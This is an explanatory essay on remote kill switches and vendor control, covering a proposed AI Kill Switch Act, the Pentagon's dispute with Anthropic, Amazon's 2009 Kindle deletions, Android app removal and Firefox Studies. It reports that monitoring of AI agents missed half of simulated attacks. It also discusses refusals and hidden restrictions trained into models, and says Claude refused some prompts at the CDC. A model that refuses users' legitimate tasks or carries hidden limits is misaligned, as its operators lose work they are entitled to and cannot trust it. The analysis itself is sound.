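A shutdown may take a model away from customers who are using it to prevent attacks. Organisations had access to Mythos 5 so that they could find and repair weaknesses in important software, and Axios reported that the withdrawal had set back the cyber defences of US allies. The Kill Switch Act would require the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same worry for businesses, whose work could stop if a model they depend on is shut down. A company can reduce that risk by testing its agents on a second vendor's model in advance, though it would pay for the extra work even if no shutdown came.

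Critics also doubt that governments will use such a power only in emergencies. The administration was already fighting Anthropic over military uses of its models when Lutnick sent the letter, and Transformer found it hard to tell whether the motive was safety or dislike of the company. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to allow only temporary restrictions, with public disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. The draft bill provides access to the courts but sets no expiry date for restrictions, and it exempts companies' confidential submissions from public records laws.

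A legal power to stop a model also does little good if nobody notices that it needs stopping. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI set up monitoring that alerts staff when an agent appears to be acting dangerously. According to Axios, staff must pause the activity unless they show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Such claims call for caution, because when Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times against 40 simulated attacks, half of the attacks escaped detection every time. An order from Washington would usually come later than a pause by the company's own staff, so a government kill switch is more useful against a company that refuses to act than against one that hasn't noticed the problem.

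### Copies that no switch reaches

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 because the weights stayed on servers that it or its cloud partners controlled. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can then download and run them on their own computers. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) notes that developers lose control at that point. An order under the Kill Switch Act could make a company close its own service, but downloaded copies would keep working, as would any stolen ones.

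This gives users of open models an odd advantage, because they can't lose access overnight. It also weakens the case for emergency shutdowns, since determined attackers would prefer a model that nobody can switch off. The case still holds in part if the best closed models are months ahead of the open ones, because stopping a closed model denies attackers its extra abilities for those months.

Stopping downloaded copies of a model would require control over the hardware. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that run only with valid authorisation. Axios notes that versions of the technology exist but that chipmakers would have to make them harder to bypass. Such chips could stop downloaded models as well as hosted ones, but whoever issued the authorisations could also switch off lawful users, including those whose models had caused no trouble.

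### When a supplier ends the service for business reasons

Companies also cut off access to models when there is no emergency. Many coding agents rely on another company's model, so a dispute between the two companies can leave users without it. In June 2025 Windsurf, which makes a coding agent, said that Anthropic had given it less than five days' notice before ending most of its direct access to Claude models. On 28 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November, 76 days later.

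Five days' notice may be enough to buy the same model through a cloud provider with spare capacity. It is hardly enough to adapt an agent to a different model, since the system prompt and tools that suit one model may work badly with another. With 76 days, Cursor had time to test replacements and warn its customers, who could finish long projects on the model they had started with. The supplier notifies the company that makes the agent, so developers who use the agent find out only if that company tells them or the news becomes public.

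Commercial suppliers can give much longer notice than Anthropic gave in June, because a supplier that has served a customer for months seldom has a safety reason to stop within the week. Windsurf's account is only one side of that dispute, and a shortage of computing capacity might force a faster cut-off than either company would like. But a shortage usually builds up over weeks, which gives the supplier time to warn its customers.

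## The Pentagon dispute over a vendor's power to alter its model

In March 2026 the US Defense Department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, partly because officials feared the company might switch off or alter its model during a military operation. Anthropic denied under oath that it could do either. The department used its own copy of Claude, which the company could not access.

### How two limits on use became a security risk

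The department, which the administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, in March 2025. Anthropic's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. That autumn the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance.

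On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said the department would otherwise declare the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The threats conflicted, because forcing Anthropic to supply Claude implied that the military could not do without a company Hegseth was threatening to label a danger to it.

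Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation on X, adding that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. On 4 March the company received formal notices under two laws. The Pentagon nevertheless allowed up to six months to phase Claude out.

### What officials feared and what Anthropic swore

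Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, wrote the four-page memo that justified the designation. In it, he warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation if the company felt the military had crossed its limits. He also raised the possibility of back doors, hidden biases and "drift", in which the model would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. On 17 March he told the court that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter the model or shut it off.

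Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, answered in sworn declarations that once Anthropic hands the model to the department or its main contractor, the company cannot change it, shut it down or see what users type. AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026) quotes him as writing that Anthropic has no "back door or remote 'kill switch'". He also said the deployed model is static, so it can't drift. To change it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which replaces the old one only after the government and its cloud provider approve.

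The government offered no evidence against this. A week after the first declaration, Michael filed another that dropped the claim about interference during an operation and discussed only the risk from new versions. Government lawyers later wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern" and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly build limits into a future model before delivering it. In a filing that Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'* quotes, Anthropic called this "a supply-chain risk designation in search of a justification".

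The change of argument is good evidence that officials did not understand the technology when they made the designation. The second fear may still have been reasonable, because Anthropic's sworn statements about deployed models address only the first.

### Two ways of running the same model

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in June because the model ran on servers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. When the customer has its own copy, the model's weights are on computers that Anthropic can't access, so a change on Anthropic's servers doesn't affect that copy.

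| | Model that Anthropic serves | Claude Gov in Pentagon systems |
|---|---|---|
| Switching it off | Anthropic can refuse the next request | Anthropic cannot; the department can stop using it |
| Changing it | Anthropic can substitute a model or adjust its safeguards | The government must test and approve a replacement |
| Watching its use | Requests pass through Anthropic's servers | Anthropic cannot see them |
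| Live safeguards | Can detect harmful use and sometimes block it | Record risk scores that Anthropic cannot read, and block nothing |
| Refusals learned in training | Part of the model | Part of the model |

A 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) shows why officials might have worried about the first column. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Government lawyers cited the incident repeatedly, but it involved a different product from the one in the Pentagon's systems. The court also found no sign that the CDC suspected malice.

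A vendor may still be able to withdraw a model that runs on another company's cloud. Amazon cut off Fable 5 in June at Anthropic's request. AI News identifies Amazon's cloud business as the provider in Ramasamy's account too, but in that case a new model also needs the government's approval. A customer that wants similar protection should find out whether its cloud provider would withdraw a model if the vendor asked.

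### Limits that arrive inside the model

The case came to centre on the issue in the table's last row. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) concedes that the company can influence how the department's models work, but "only prior to operational deployment". A model that learned during training to refuse a task will still refuse it on a computer with no outside connection. Anthropic trains Claude Gov differently from its commercial models, partly so that it doesn't refuse to handle classified material.

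The two disputed limits were in the usage policy, a contract that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing on the Pentagon's systems. But Anthropic could in principle train the same limits into a later version of the model. The department's main protection is its own testing. Before approving a model, the department and the cloud providers give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with those of other models and people.

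Suppose a model refuses one in every 1,000 requests of the kind the testers try. The chance that *n* independent tests produce no refusal is (1 − 1/1,000)^*n*, which is about 37% for 1,000 tests and less than 0.01% for 10,000, so 10,000 tests would almost certainly expose the problem. But if the model refused only in one unusual kind of operation that no tester had thought to include, more tests of other kinds would not reveal the refusals.

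The California court noted that the department tests Claude on the situations it plans to use the model for, and that the government offered no evidence that this testing was inadequate. The department had also audited its existing Anthropic technology, and its lawyers did not claim that the audit had found anything malicious. The lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The remaining difference between Anthropic and other vendors was that officials said they did not trust Anthropic.

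### The appeals court sides with the Pentagon

On 25 September 2026 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld one of the two designations by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic admits encoding restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from performing government users' tasks.

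The majority also relied on a dispute over Claude's use in an overseas operation. Anthropic gave the court press reports identifying the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). An Anthropic executive had asked a software supplier about Claude's use in the operation. Before the designation, Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use, and the government identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop it. The majority still thought the episode left officials unsure whether Claude would perform when they needed it.

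The designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority read "manipulate" as "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, which quotes the phrase from Anthropic's later petition. On that reading, the vendor's motive doesn't matter. Katsas had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but held that the law depends on what the company does.

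The Pentagon has a sensible answer to the claim that Anthropic has no kill switch. A commander is no better off if a system fails because of its training than if somebody in San Francisco turned it off. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas's concern that a critical defence system might "fail to engage" as expected.

But nearly every software company arranges or controls how its product works. A supplier that openly limits a database to 500 users would seem to manipulate it in this sense. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries. She warned that a contractor would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat.

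The law also requires the Secretary to find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Anthropic argued that the Pentagon could have ended its contracts by the usual means, and Amodei had offered to help it move to another vendor. In the California case, the government replied that its ordinary powers would not deal adequately with Claude when Anthropic was a subcontractor. That is plausible, since a defence contractor might build Claude into a product that the Pentagon buys. However, Michael's memo never mentioned this problem, and the California court pointed to existing rules on subcontractors that the department had not shown to be insufficient.

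The 2018 law also normally gives a company notice and 30 days to respond before a designation. Hegseth used an exception for urgent cases, although the department planned to keep using Claude for months. The majority considered the procedural failures harmless because an earlier response would not have changed Hegseth's decision. It also held that Anthropic had received a fair chance to object afterwards. *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026) reports that the department reaffirmed the designation in early June. Still, an earlier exchange could at least have corrected the mistaken belief that Anthropic could access the Pentagon's systems.

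### The finding of retaliation in California

On 27 August, a month before the appeals ruling, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the other designation. The law behind it covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". Lin held that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms, and that the government had no concrete reason to think Anthropic would sabotage its model.

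Lin also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. In his memo, Michael attributed the company's higher risk level partly to its "increasingly hostile manner through the press." The department prepared its justification one business day after Hegseth announced the result. On 4 March, two days after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, Michael emailed Amodei about a possible contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Officials later discussed working with the company on its Mythos model.

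The appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's decision. The different wording of the two laws explains how one designation could fall while the other stood, but not why the courts differed on Hegseth's motive. The appeals majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term. Lin noted that government lawyers claimed to fear secret changes whatever the contract said, which implied that accepting the term would not have spared the company. Yet Hegseth's February ultimatum suggested that it would have. The evidence of retaliation is strongest for the wider measures, such as the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic, which the government conceded had no legal basis.

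Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. The administration urged the court on 18 November to refuse, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). While the September ruling stands, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. Other federal agencies can still use it.

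### Who should hold the switch

Michael's original fear would have had a factual basis if the Pentagon's copies of Claude had come with the kind of shutdown control that the AI Kill Switch Act would require. In June, three months after the Pentagon treated a possible cut-off as a national security threat, the Commerce Department's export order caused a cut-off for Anthropic's commercial customers.

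These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the bill would let the government order a shutdown, while the Pentagon feared one that Anthropic initiated on its own. If a model runs in a customer's own systems, the customer could control the kill switch, and the government could order the customer to use it.

Noticing an emergency is harder, because Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts and would learn that Claude Gov was misbehaving only if the department told it. If Anthropic found a dangerous flaw through its own testing, it could warn the department and offer a new model, but it couldn't stop the old one. The Pentagon has staff who can act on such a warning at any hour. A small company with its own copy of a model might not, and might reasonably prefer the vendor to keep a kill switch.

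### Contracts, approval and isolation

A contract can deal with limits that both sides know about. According to Michael, Anthropic said at a meeting in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time for permission to exceed one of its limits. Nobody running a military operation would want to depend on that call. The contract could have set out exceptions in advance, or required Anthropic to disclose every restriction it had trained into the model. But officials could not use a contract to find a restriction that the vendor had hidden, and compensation after a failed operation would be a poor remedy.

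Anthropic argues that a real saboteur would have accepted the Pentagon's terms and broken them secretly. This is a good reason to doubt that the company planned sabotage, but it doesn't answer the majority's concern about restrictions that Anthropic imposes openly. However, if suppliers risk a designation by stating their limits, the next one may disclose less, and the department would have to discover more of those limits by testing.

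When a customer must approve updates, the vendor cannot change a working model without warning. The Pentagon already had this control, so it could have kept its current Claude and refused any later version it distrusted. But urgent safety repairs must then wait for the same tests as any other new model. The vendor can also refuse to supply a newer model, leaving the customer with one that becomes more outdated each year.

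The Pentagon already had technical isolation, which removes the vendor's live control but does not change what the model learned before delivery. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026), who also filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, stresses the uncertainty a military customer faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. The concern is valid, and isolation alone does not resolve it. A second supplier would help more. The department could give both companies' models the same tasks, investigate cases where only one refuses, and switch to the other model if a refusal interfered with its work.

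A company that wants this kind of isolation for a coding agent has to isolate the client too, because Ramasamy's statements concern only the model. Even if the company runs a freely downloadable model in its own data centre, an automatic overnight update to the client could change which actions the agent takes without asking permission.

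## Amazon's deletion of Kindle books in 2009

In July 2009, Amazon deleted George Orwell's *1984* and *Animal Farm* from customers' Kindles because it had sold the copies without the right to do so. The Pentagon could block Anthropic's access to a model the company had already delivered, but Kindle buyers had no such protection from Amazon. Amazon refunded the price and apologised. In September it settled a lawsuit by promising to delete books only in certain circumstances.

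### How the books disappeared

Italie (2009) reported in *Pirated copies of Orwell books pulled from Kindle* that a third party without the rights had added the books through Amazon's self-service publishing system. When the rights holder complained, Amazon stopped selling the copies and deleted the ones it had already sold. It removed them over the same mobile phone network that Kindles used to download books.

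One buyer, Antoine Bruguier, kept the messages he received. They appear in *Gawronski et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al* (2009), the complaint that began the lawsuit.

| July 2009 | What Amazon told Bruguier |
|---|---|
| 16 July, 3:17 p.m. | It had processed his refund of $3.20 |
| 16 July, 11:44 p.m. | It had found "a problem" with the book, which would disappear once the Kindle's wireless was on |
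| 17 July, 1:28 p.m. | It could offer no further explanation or action (he had asked to keep the book) |
| 17 July, 10:37 p.m. | It did not have the rights to sell the book |

Bruguier had not asked for a refund, and waited 31 hours after the first message to learn why he got one. Amazon's customer service suggested to other customers that the publisher had chosen to withdraw the books, an explanation that a company spokesman later called incorrect.

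The second email gave Bruguier a warning of sorts, since a reader who saw it in time could presumably have kept the book by leaving the wireless off. Van Tassel (2011), in *Remote Deletion Technology, License Agreements, and the Distribution of Copyrighted Works*, calls the recall "instantaneous and complete", but each copy stayed on its Kindle until the device connected. Justin Gawronski, a 17-year-old student in Michigan, still had *1984* on 20 July. He had read about the deletions online, and when he turned on his Kindle, the book opened where he had left off and vanished moments later.

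Gawronski had paid $0.99 for the book, a summer homework assignment, and had made many notes in it. The notes stayed on the Kindle in a separate file, but they no longer pointed to any text. The complaint gives the example of a note that reads "remember this paragraph for your thesis", which is useless without the paragraph.

Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, apologised on the Kindle forum on 23 July, calling the company's solution "stupid, thoughtless, and painfully out of line with our principles" (reproduced in Jerz, 2009). In September Amazon offered to return the books with the customers' notes or pay $30 instead (Associated Press, *Amazon offers to replace Orwell books on Kindles*, 2009). By then Amazon had the rights to distribute the books.

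Amazon could have replaced the deleted books in July for very little money. It deleted them from fewer than 2,000 Kindles, according to the settlement papers cited in AFP's *Amazon settles suit over deleted Orwell books* (2009). On 30 July, the Kindle editions of the two books cost $9.99 and $6.99. Even at those retail prices, replacing both on 2,000 Kindles would have cost less than $34,000, and the rights holder would have received its share of the sales. Amazon later paid the plaintiffs' lawyers $150,000.

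### Whether Amazon had the right

Amazon's licence gave Kindle buyers the right to keep a "permanent copy" of each book, but also described the books as licensed to them. The plaintiffs claimed that Amazon had broken this contract, interfered with their property and violated a federal law against computer hacking. They also said that Amazon had never disclosed that it could delete a book. The parties settled before any court ruled on these claims.

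Van Tassel compares Amazon's action with what a court could have ordered. In a copyright case, a US judge can order infringing copies seized and destroyed, but one federal court held that this power does not extend to innocent buyers. The rights holder must also sue first, and may have to post a bond and show that it will probably win. Amazon deleted its customers' copies on the basis of a complaint, though a judge might well have refused to order this even after a hearing.

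Printed books are much harder to recall. In 2010 the Pentagon agreed to buy the whole first printing, about 10,000 copies, of *Operation Dark Heart*, a former intelligence officer's memoir. But several dozen copies had already gone to the media, and some later sold for hundreds of dollars or more.

Van Tassel also points out that some courts decide whether a customer has bought a copy or only licensed it by asking whether the seller kept a way to get it back. A company that builds a remote delete function therefore strengthens its argument that the customer never owned the copy. Van Tassel proposes that courts enforce such licences only if people can get a permanent copy of the same work elsewhere. Amazon's licence for *1984* would pass, because printed copies are easy to find. The proposal protects the public's access to books, but it would not have helped Gawronski, who could have bought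 a paperback but would still have had to redo his notes.

### The settlement's list

The parties filed the settlement on 25 September 2009. Amazon promised not to "remotely delete or modify" books on Kindles bought and used in the United States, with four exceptions that TechFlash's *Amazon settles lawsuit over deleted Kindle copy of '1984'* (2009) quotes in full.

| Amazon may act if | Type of reason | Does the user have to know? |
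|---|---|---|
| The user consents | Agreement | Yes, beforehand |
| The user requests a refund or fails to pay | Commercial | Not if a payment fails |
| A court or regulator requires it | Legal | No |
| It is reasonably necessary to protect the consumer, the device or its network | Safety | No |

The list would have prevented the July deletion, since a rights holder's complaint fits none of the exceptions. It covers changes to a book as well as deletion, so Amazon could not quietly substitute a different text.

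Only the fourth exception is meant for emergencies, and it does not require Amazon to show that the danger is urgent. The settlement's example is harmful code hidden in a book, but "protect the consumer" might also cover a first-aid manual that recommends the wrong dose of a medicine. Amazon would be the first to decide whether the exception applied. A court order could also concern an emergency, but it could equally follow a years-long libel case.

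The second exception, for refunds and failed payments, is mostly fair, because someone who gets their money back can't expect to keep the book. Deletion after a failed payment is harder on the reader, because if a bank declines a card by mistake, they may find out only when the book disappears.

The list's main weakness is that it limits Amazon's reasons for acting but doesn't require Amazon to explain its actions to the user. A person can't consent without knowing what Amazon plans to do, but in the other cases on the list, Amazon could delete a book and leave its owner to guess why, as Bruguier had to. Even in an emergency, Amazon could send an explanation afterwards without slowing the repair.

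According to eWeek's *Amazon Settles Kindle Suit, but Will Other Issues Follow?* (2009), the promise also excludes applications, "software or other code", blogs, and publications that the publisher means to replace with newer versions. Amazon therefore kept full control over the Kindle's own software.

Other Kindle owners may not have been able to enforce the promise. In its *Order of Dismissal* (2009), the US District Court for the Western District of Washington noted that it had never certified the case as a class action and that the settlement did not purport to bind anyone except the named parties. Amazon's September offer of the books or $30 to every affected customer had made certification unlikely, which helped limit the promise to two of those customers.

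Amazon's current *Kindle Store Terms of Use*, updated on 21 October 2026, do not repeat the list and no longer include the words "permanent copy". Books are now "licensed, not sold", and Amazon reserves the right to change or end the service "at any time without notice", although consumer law in some places now restricts changes to digital products.

In at least one later case, Amazon sent an email asking permission to replace a faulty Kindle edition. Readers discussed the email in comments at The New Atlantis, and one suggested letting customers keep the old copy, with their notes, alongside the corrected one. That would be better than consent alone, because customers wouldn't have to choose between the corrected text and their notes.

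### Kill switches in the first app stores

Apple had faced questions about a similar power a year earlier. In August 2008 a developer found that the iPhone could contact an Apple server for a list of unauthorised apps, and people took this for a kill switch. Gruber (2008) reported, from a source at Apple, that the list only stopped apps from using the phone's location. But Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, confirmed to the Wall Street Journal on 11 August that a kill switch did exist, according to Consumerist's *Jobs Confirms iPhone 'Kill Switch'* (2008). Jobs said Apple needed it in case a malicious program got into the App Store, and that "we would be irresponsible not to have a lever like that to pull". The outsiders had found a real remote control but misunderstood what it did, and anyone who reads flag names in Claude Code's leaked source could make the same mistake.

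Before the first Android phone went on sale in October 2008, Google disclosed that it could remove apps from users' phones. In the terms for Android Market, its app store, it reserved the right to do this "at its sole discretion" if an app broke its agreement with developers. Computerwoche's *The Android fine print* (2008) adds that Google promised to make reasonable efforts to recover the user's money from the developer. Google was more open about this power than Apple or Amazon had been, but the power was broad, because an app can break a developer agreement without endangering anyone.

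Google first used its ability to remove apps from phones remotely in June 2010, on an app by the security researcher Jon Oberheide. He presented the app as a preview of a *Twilight* film, but it regularly contacted a server for new code and ran whatever it received. He wanted to show how an attacker could get an app onto many phones, then take over the phones once a suitable flaw appeared. He sent it no malicious code, and withdrew it from the store when Google asked. Later that day, a notification on his phone showed that Google had also removed the installed copy.

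*Remote Kill and Install on Google Android* (Oberheide, 2010) explains how Google could remotely install and delete apps on Android phones. Each phone kept a connection open to Google's servers. When a user pressed "Install", the server sent the phone an `INSTALL_ASSET` message, and the phone downloaded the app. A similar message, `REMOVE_ASSET`, made the phone delete an app. Oberheide accepted remote removal for its security benefits but worried more about remote installation, since an attacker who took over Google's servers might be able to put malicious apps on every connected phone.

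Google justified the remote removal function as a way to act quickly in an emergency, but did not describe its first use as an emergency. Cannings (2010), writing for Google in *Exercising Our Remote Application Removal Feature*, said that Oberheide's two apps were "practically useless", could not read private data and were already gone from most phones. Google removed the remaining copies "to complete the cleanup". Their removal was not urgent, but there was a reasonable case for it because an app that runs any code it receives could become dangerous later.

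In March 2011, Google learned of malicious apps that exploited flaws in older versions of Android. Symantec, a security company, estimated that 50,000 to 200,000 people had downloaded at least one of them in four days, according to Dark Reading's *Google Targets Android Malware Using Kill Switch*. Google removed the apps from people's phones and remotely installed a tool that undid the damage. Users did not have to do anything, and they could not refuse. Cannings (2011), in *An Update on Android Market Security*, told affected users to expect an email within 72 hours, a notification that the tool was on their phone, and a second email after the repair.

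### Why removing malware met less objection

In about ten of the roughly 50 comments under Google's 2011 announcement, people objected to Google's remote power over phones or worried about it. One person wanted Google to ask first, and another imagined an intruder using the switch to wipe every phone. More commenters complained that Google had let the apps into its store or had been slow to react. Blog commenters don't represent all users, but many of these commenters wanted Google to intervene sooner, whereas Kindle owners wanted Amazon to leave their books alone.

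Amazon deleted a book that Kindle owners had wanted and received. The deletion benefited the rights holder, whom Amazon could have paid instead. Deleting malware remotely is different because people who install malware have been deceived about what it does, and most will be glad to lose it.

Delay also matters much more with malware. An attacker can keep stealing data while a malicious app stays on a phone, but an unauthorised copy of *1984* does no further harm by staying on a Kindle for another week. Amazon had time to explain the problem, ask each reader's permission and arrange a replacement.

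Better notice probably helped Google, but it can't explain the whole difference. If Amazon had sent Bruguier a clear email a week in advance, he would still have lost a book he liked. The book's content also made things worse for Amazon. In *1984*, officials destroy inconvenient documents by dropping them into a "memory hole", and both the press and the plaintiffs' lawyers emphasized the parallel. The complaint mentions reports that Amazon had deleted copies of Harry Potter and Ayn Rand books earlier that year, but it was the Orwell deletion that led to the lawsuit.

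### What an agent's user could lose

A developer who loses access to a coding agent is in a position similar to Gawronski's. The project's files and the developer's permission rules and standing instructions stay on the disk. But the rules refer to one client's tools, and some instructions may exist only to correct one model's habits. For instance, Milco's note telling Claude Code that its user was watching would be of little use with an agent that already asked enough questions.

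Amazon could make readers' notes useful again by returning the book. *Gawronski v. Amazon Update*, a post on the blog of the law review MTTLR, points out that this still left Amazon in control of when and where readers could use their notes. An AI vendor may not be able to restore the same product. Fable 5, for example, returned in July 2026 with stricter safeguards.

Gawronski complained that "when I buy a book on the Kindle, I don't really own it", as the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon to pay $150,000 over Kindle eating Orwell* (2009) reported. People who subscribe to an agent presumably don't expect to own the model, but they may think of the installed client as theirs, since they chose its settings and it runs on their own computer. The journalist Farhad Manjoo, quoted by Poynter (2009), wrote that e-books and mobile apps come with "digital strings that stretch back to a single decider".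 A hosted agent depends on its vendor even more, because it needs a response from the vendor's servers at every step, while a Kindle book worked without Amazon's help until Amazon deleted it.

A promise like Amazon's would therefore do little for the agent's user, even if it had no exception for software, because a vendor can end the product without deleting anything. A promise of advance notice, like the 76 days that OpenAI gave Cursor, would better protect work in progress.

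## Firefox's remote channel, used for a promotion in 2017 and a repair in 2019

In December 2017 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, used a system meant for experiments to send users an add-on that promoted a television series. In May 2019 it used the same system to send out an emergency repair after an expired certificate disabled most Firefox add-ons. That first repair could not reach people who had turned the system off.

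### How Studies worked

Mozilla tests changes on some Firefox users before everyone gets them, in experiments called Shield Studies or Studies. Every six hours, Firefox contacts a Mozilla service called Normandy, which can send it an *add-on* (a small program that extends the browser) or a new value for a setting. According to Mozilla's wiki page *Firefox/Shield/Shield Studies*, a study usually lasts 14 days, after which Firefox removes it and returns to its previous state. Unlike a feature flag, a study could deliver new code without a new Firefox release.

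Mozilla enrolled most users in studies automatically. When it asked randomly selected people to opt in to a study, only 1–2% took part, and such a small group of volunteers may not resemble other users. Mozilla limited automatic studies to the basic data it already collected by default, and asked users before collecting more.

Users could refuse all studies by clearing a box in Firefox's settings. Studies also depended on telemetry, so turning off telemetry stopped them too, much as it later stopped feature flags for Claude Code users. For a time, people who used Firefox in a language other than English had no separate box, and an early edition of Mozilla's help page *About Studies* told them to turn off telemetry instead.

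### The Mr. Robot add-on

In December 2017 Firefox users began to find an add-on called Looking Glass in their browsers. Its description read "MY REALITY IS JUST DIFFERENT THAN YOURS" and credited the PUG Experience Group. A user named James found no explanation online and asked on Mozilla's support forum whether it was malware (*Unknown Mozilla dev addon "Looking Glass 1.0.3" on browser*). A developer, anaran, filed a bug report saying that the add-on looked "like the work of creeps" (*Is the Looking Glass extension a prank?*).

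These suspicions were reasonable. gHacks' *Mozilla creates Shield study rules to avoid another Mr.Robot disaster* points out that the add-on had appeared without the user installing it, as malware does, and that neither its name nor its description revealed its purpose. The description included a Mozilla email address, but anyone could have put it there.

Looking Glass was part of a puzzle game for fans of *Mr. Robot*, a series about hackers. *Looking Glass Add-on*, an apology by Mozilla's marketing chief, Jascha Kaykas-Wolff, describes the promotion as an unpaid collaboration. Mozilla sent the add-on to English-speaking users switched off, and it collected no data. If a fan turned it on, it revealed a clue on the game's website and briefly inverted certain words on other pages. Morris (2017) reported that the only permission users had given was for Studies, which was reportedly on by default.

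Kaykas-Wolff had at first defended the secrecy as a way to surprise fans. Announcing a puzzle does spoil some of the surprise, but fans could have installed the add-on themselves. Mozilla soon let them do so by moving it to its public add-on site, and ended the study early.

Mozilla's *Retrospective*, published after an internal review, explains that the add-on passed the privacy review because it collected no data. But an experiment has to collect data to answer a question, so the reviewers should have realized that Looking Glass was not an experiment. Mozilla also admitted that it had been "deliberately misleading" in naming the add-on.

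The technical review is harder to reconstruct. One commenter on anaran's bug report asked for the tracking record that every study was supposed to have, and later heard that it existed but was private. Another had asked around and found no Firefox peer (a developer trusted to review changes to the browser) who had worked on the add-on or reviewed it.

On 29 January 2018 Mozilla added principles to its wiki page on studies. They require every study to answer a specific question, start from a written hypothesis and have an accurate name. Staff who are not evaluating an idea must use "other means of shipping your code".

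Mozilla also tightened its approval rules, according to a revision of its *Shield Studies FAQ*. The old text required approval from a product manager, the testing team and the release managers, and described most reviews as "pro forma and straightforward", a phrase Mozilla deleted. For studies that install an add-on, the new text also required approval from a Firefox peer and a data steward, who checks data collection, and all approvers had to sign off explicitly in the study's launch record. Studies that only change a setting don't need these two additional approvals.

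The new rules made it harder for one department to misuse the system. None of them required Mozilla to notify users when a study arrived, though users who knew about the browser's `about:studies` page could see the studies on their computer.

### How one certificate disabled most add-ons

Since 2015, Firefox has required add-ons to carry a digital signature showing that they have met Mozilla's minimum standard of review. Mozilla introduced the rule after serious problems with malicious add-ons. Firefox checks each signature with *certificates*, files that tie a name to a cryptographic key for a fixed period.

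In Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019), Eric Rescorla, the Firefox team's chief technology officer, explains how the certificates form a chain. Firefox comes with a root certificate. Every few years Mozilla uses the root to sign an intermediate certificate, which it uses to sign a separate certificate for each add-on. Firefox accepts an add-on only if it can follow valid certificates from the add-on back to the root. Nearly all of the more than 15,000 add-ons depended on the same intermediate certificate, which expired just after 1:00 UTC on 4 May 2019.

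Firefox rechecks its add-ons about once every 24 hours, at a different time for each user, so the add-ons stopped working gradually. Mooney estimates in *Add-ons Incident Retrospective Summary* that 40 to 50% of Firefox users have add-ons. Many use them to block advertisements or protect their privacy. The date alone caused the add-ons to stop working, without anyone at Mozilla sending an instruction to disable them.

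Staff knew that the certificate was about to expire. Saint-Andre and Miller (2019), in *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report*, found that the teams running the signing servers thought Firefox ignored the expiration dates on signing certificates. Mozilla had stopped checking those dates on individual add-ons' certificates after an earlier outage, but Firefox still checked the date on the intermediate certificate. Mozilla did not test Firefox with the clock set to a future date, which could have exposed the mistake.

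### The repair

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 May, just after 1:00 | The certificate expires, and Mozilla soon learns of the problem |
| 4 May, about 7:00 | Mozilla uses a study to postpone the daily check |
| 4 May, 9:44 | Mozilla begins sending a new certificate through Studies |
| 4 May, about 16:00 to 22:00 | Most users have the new certificate |
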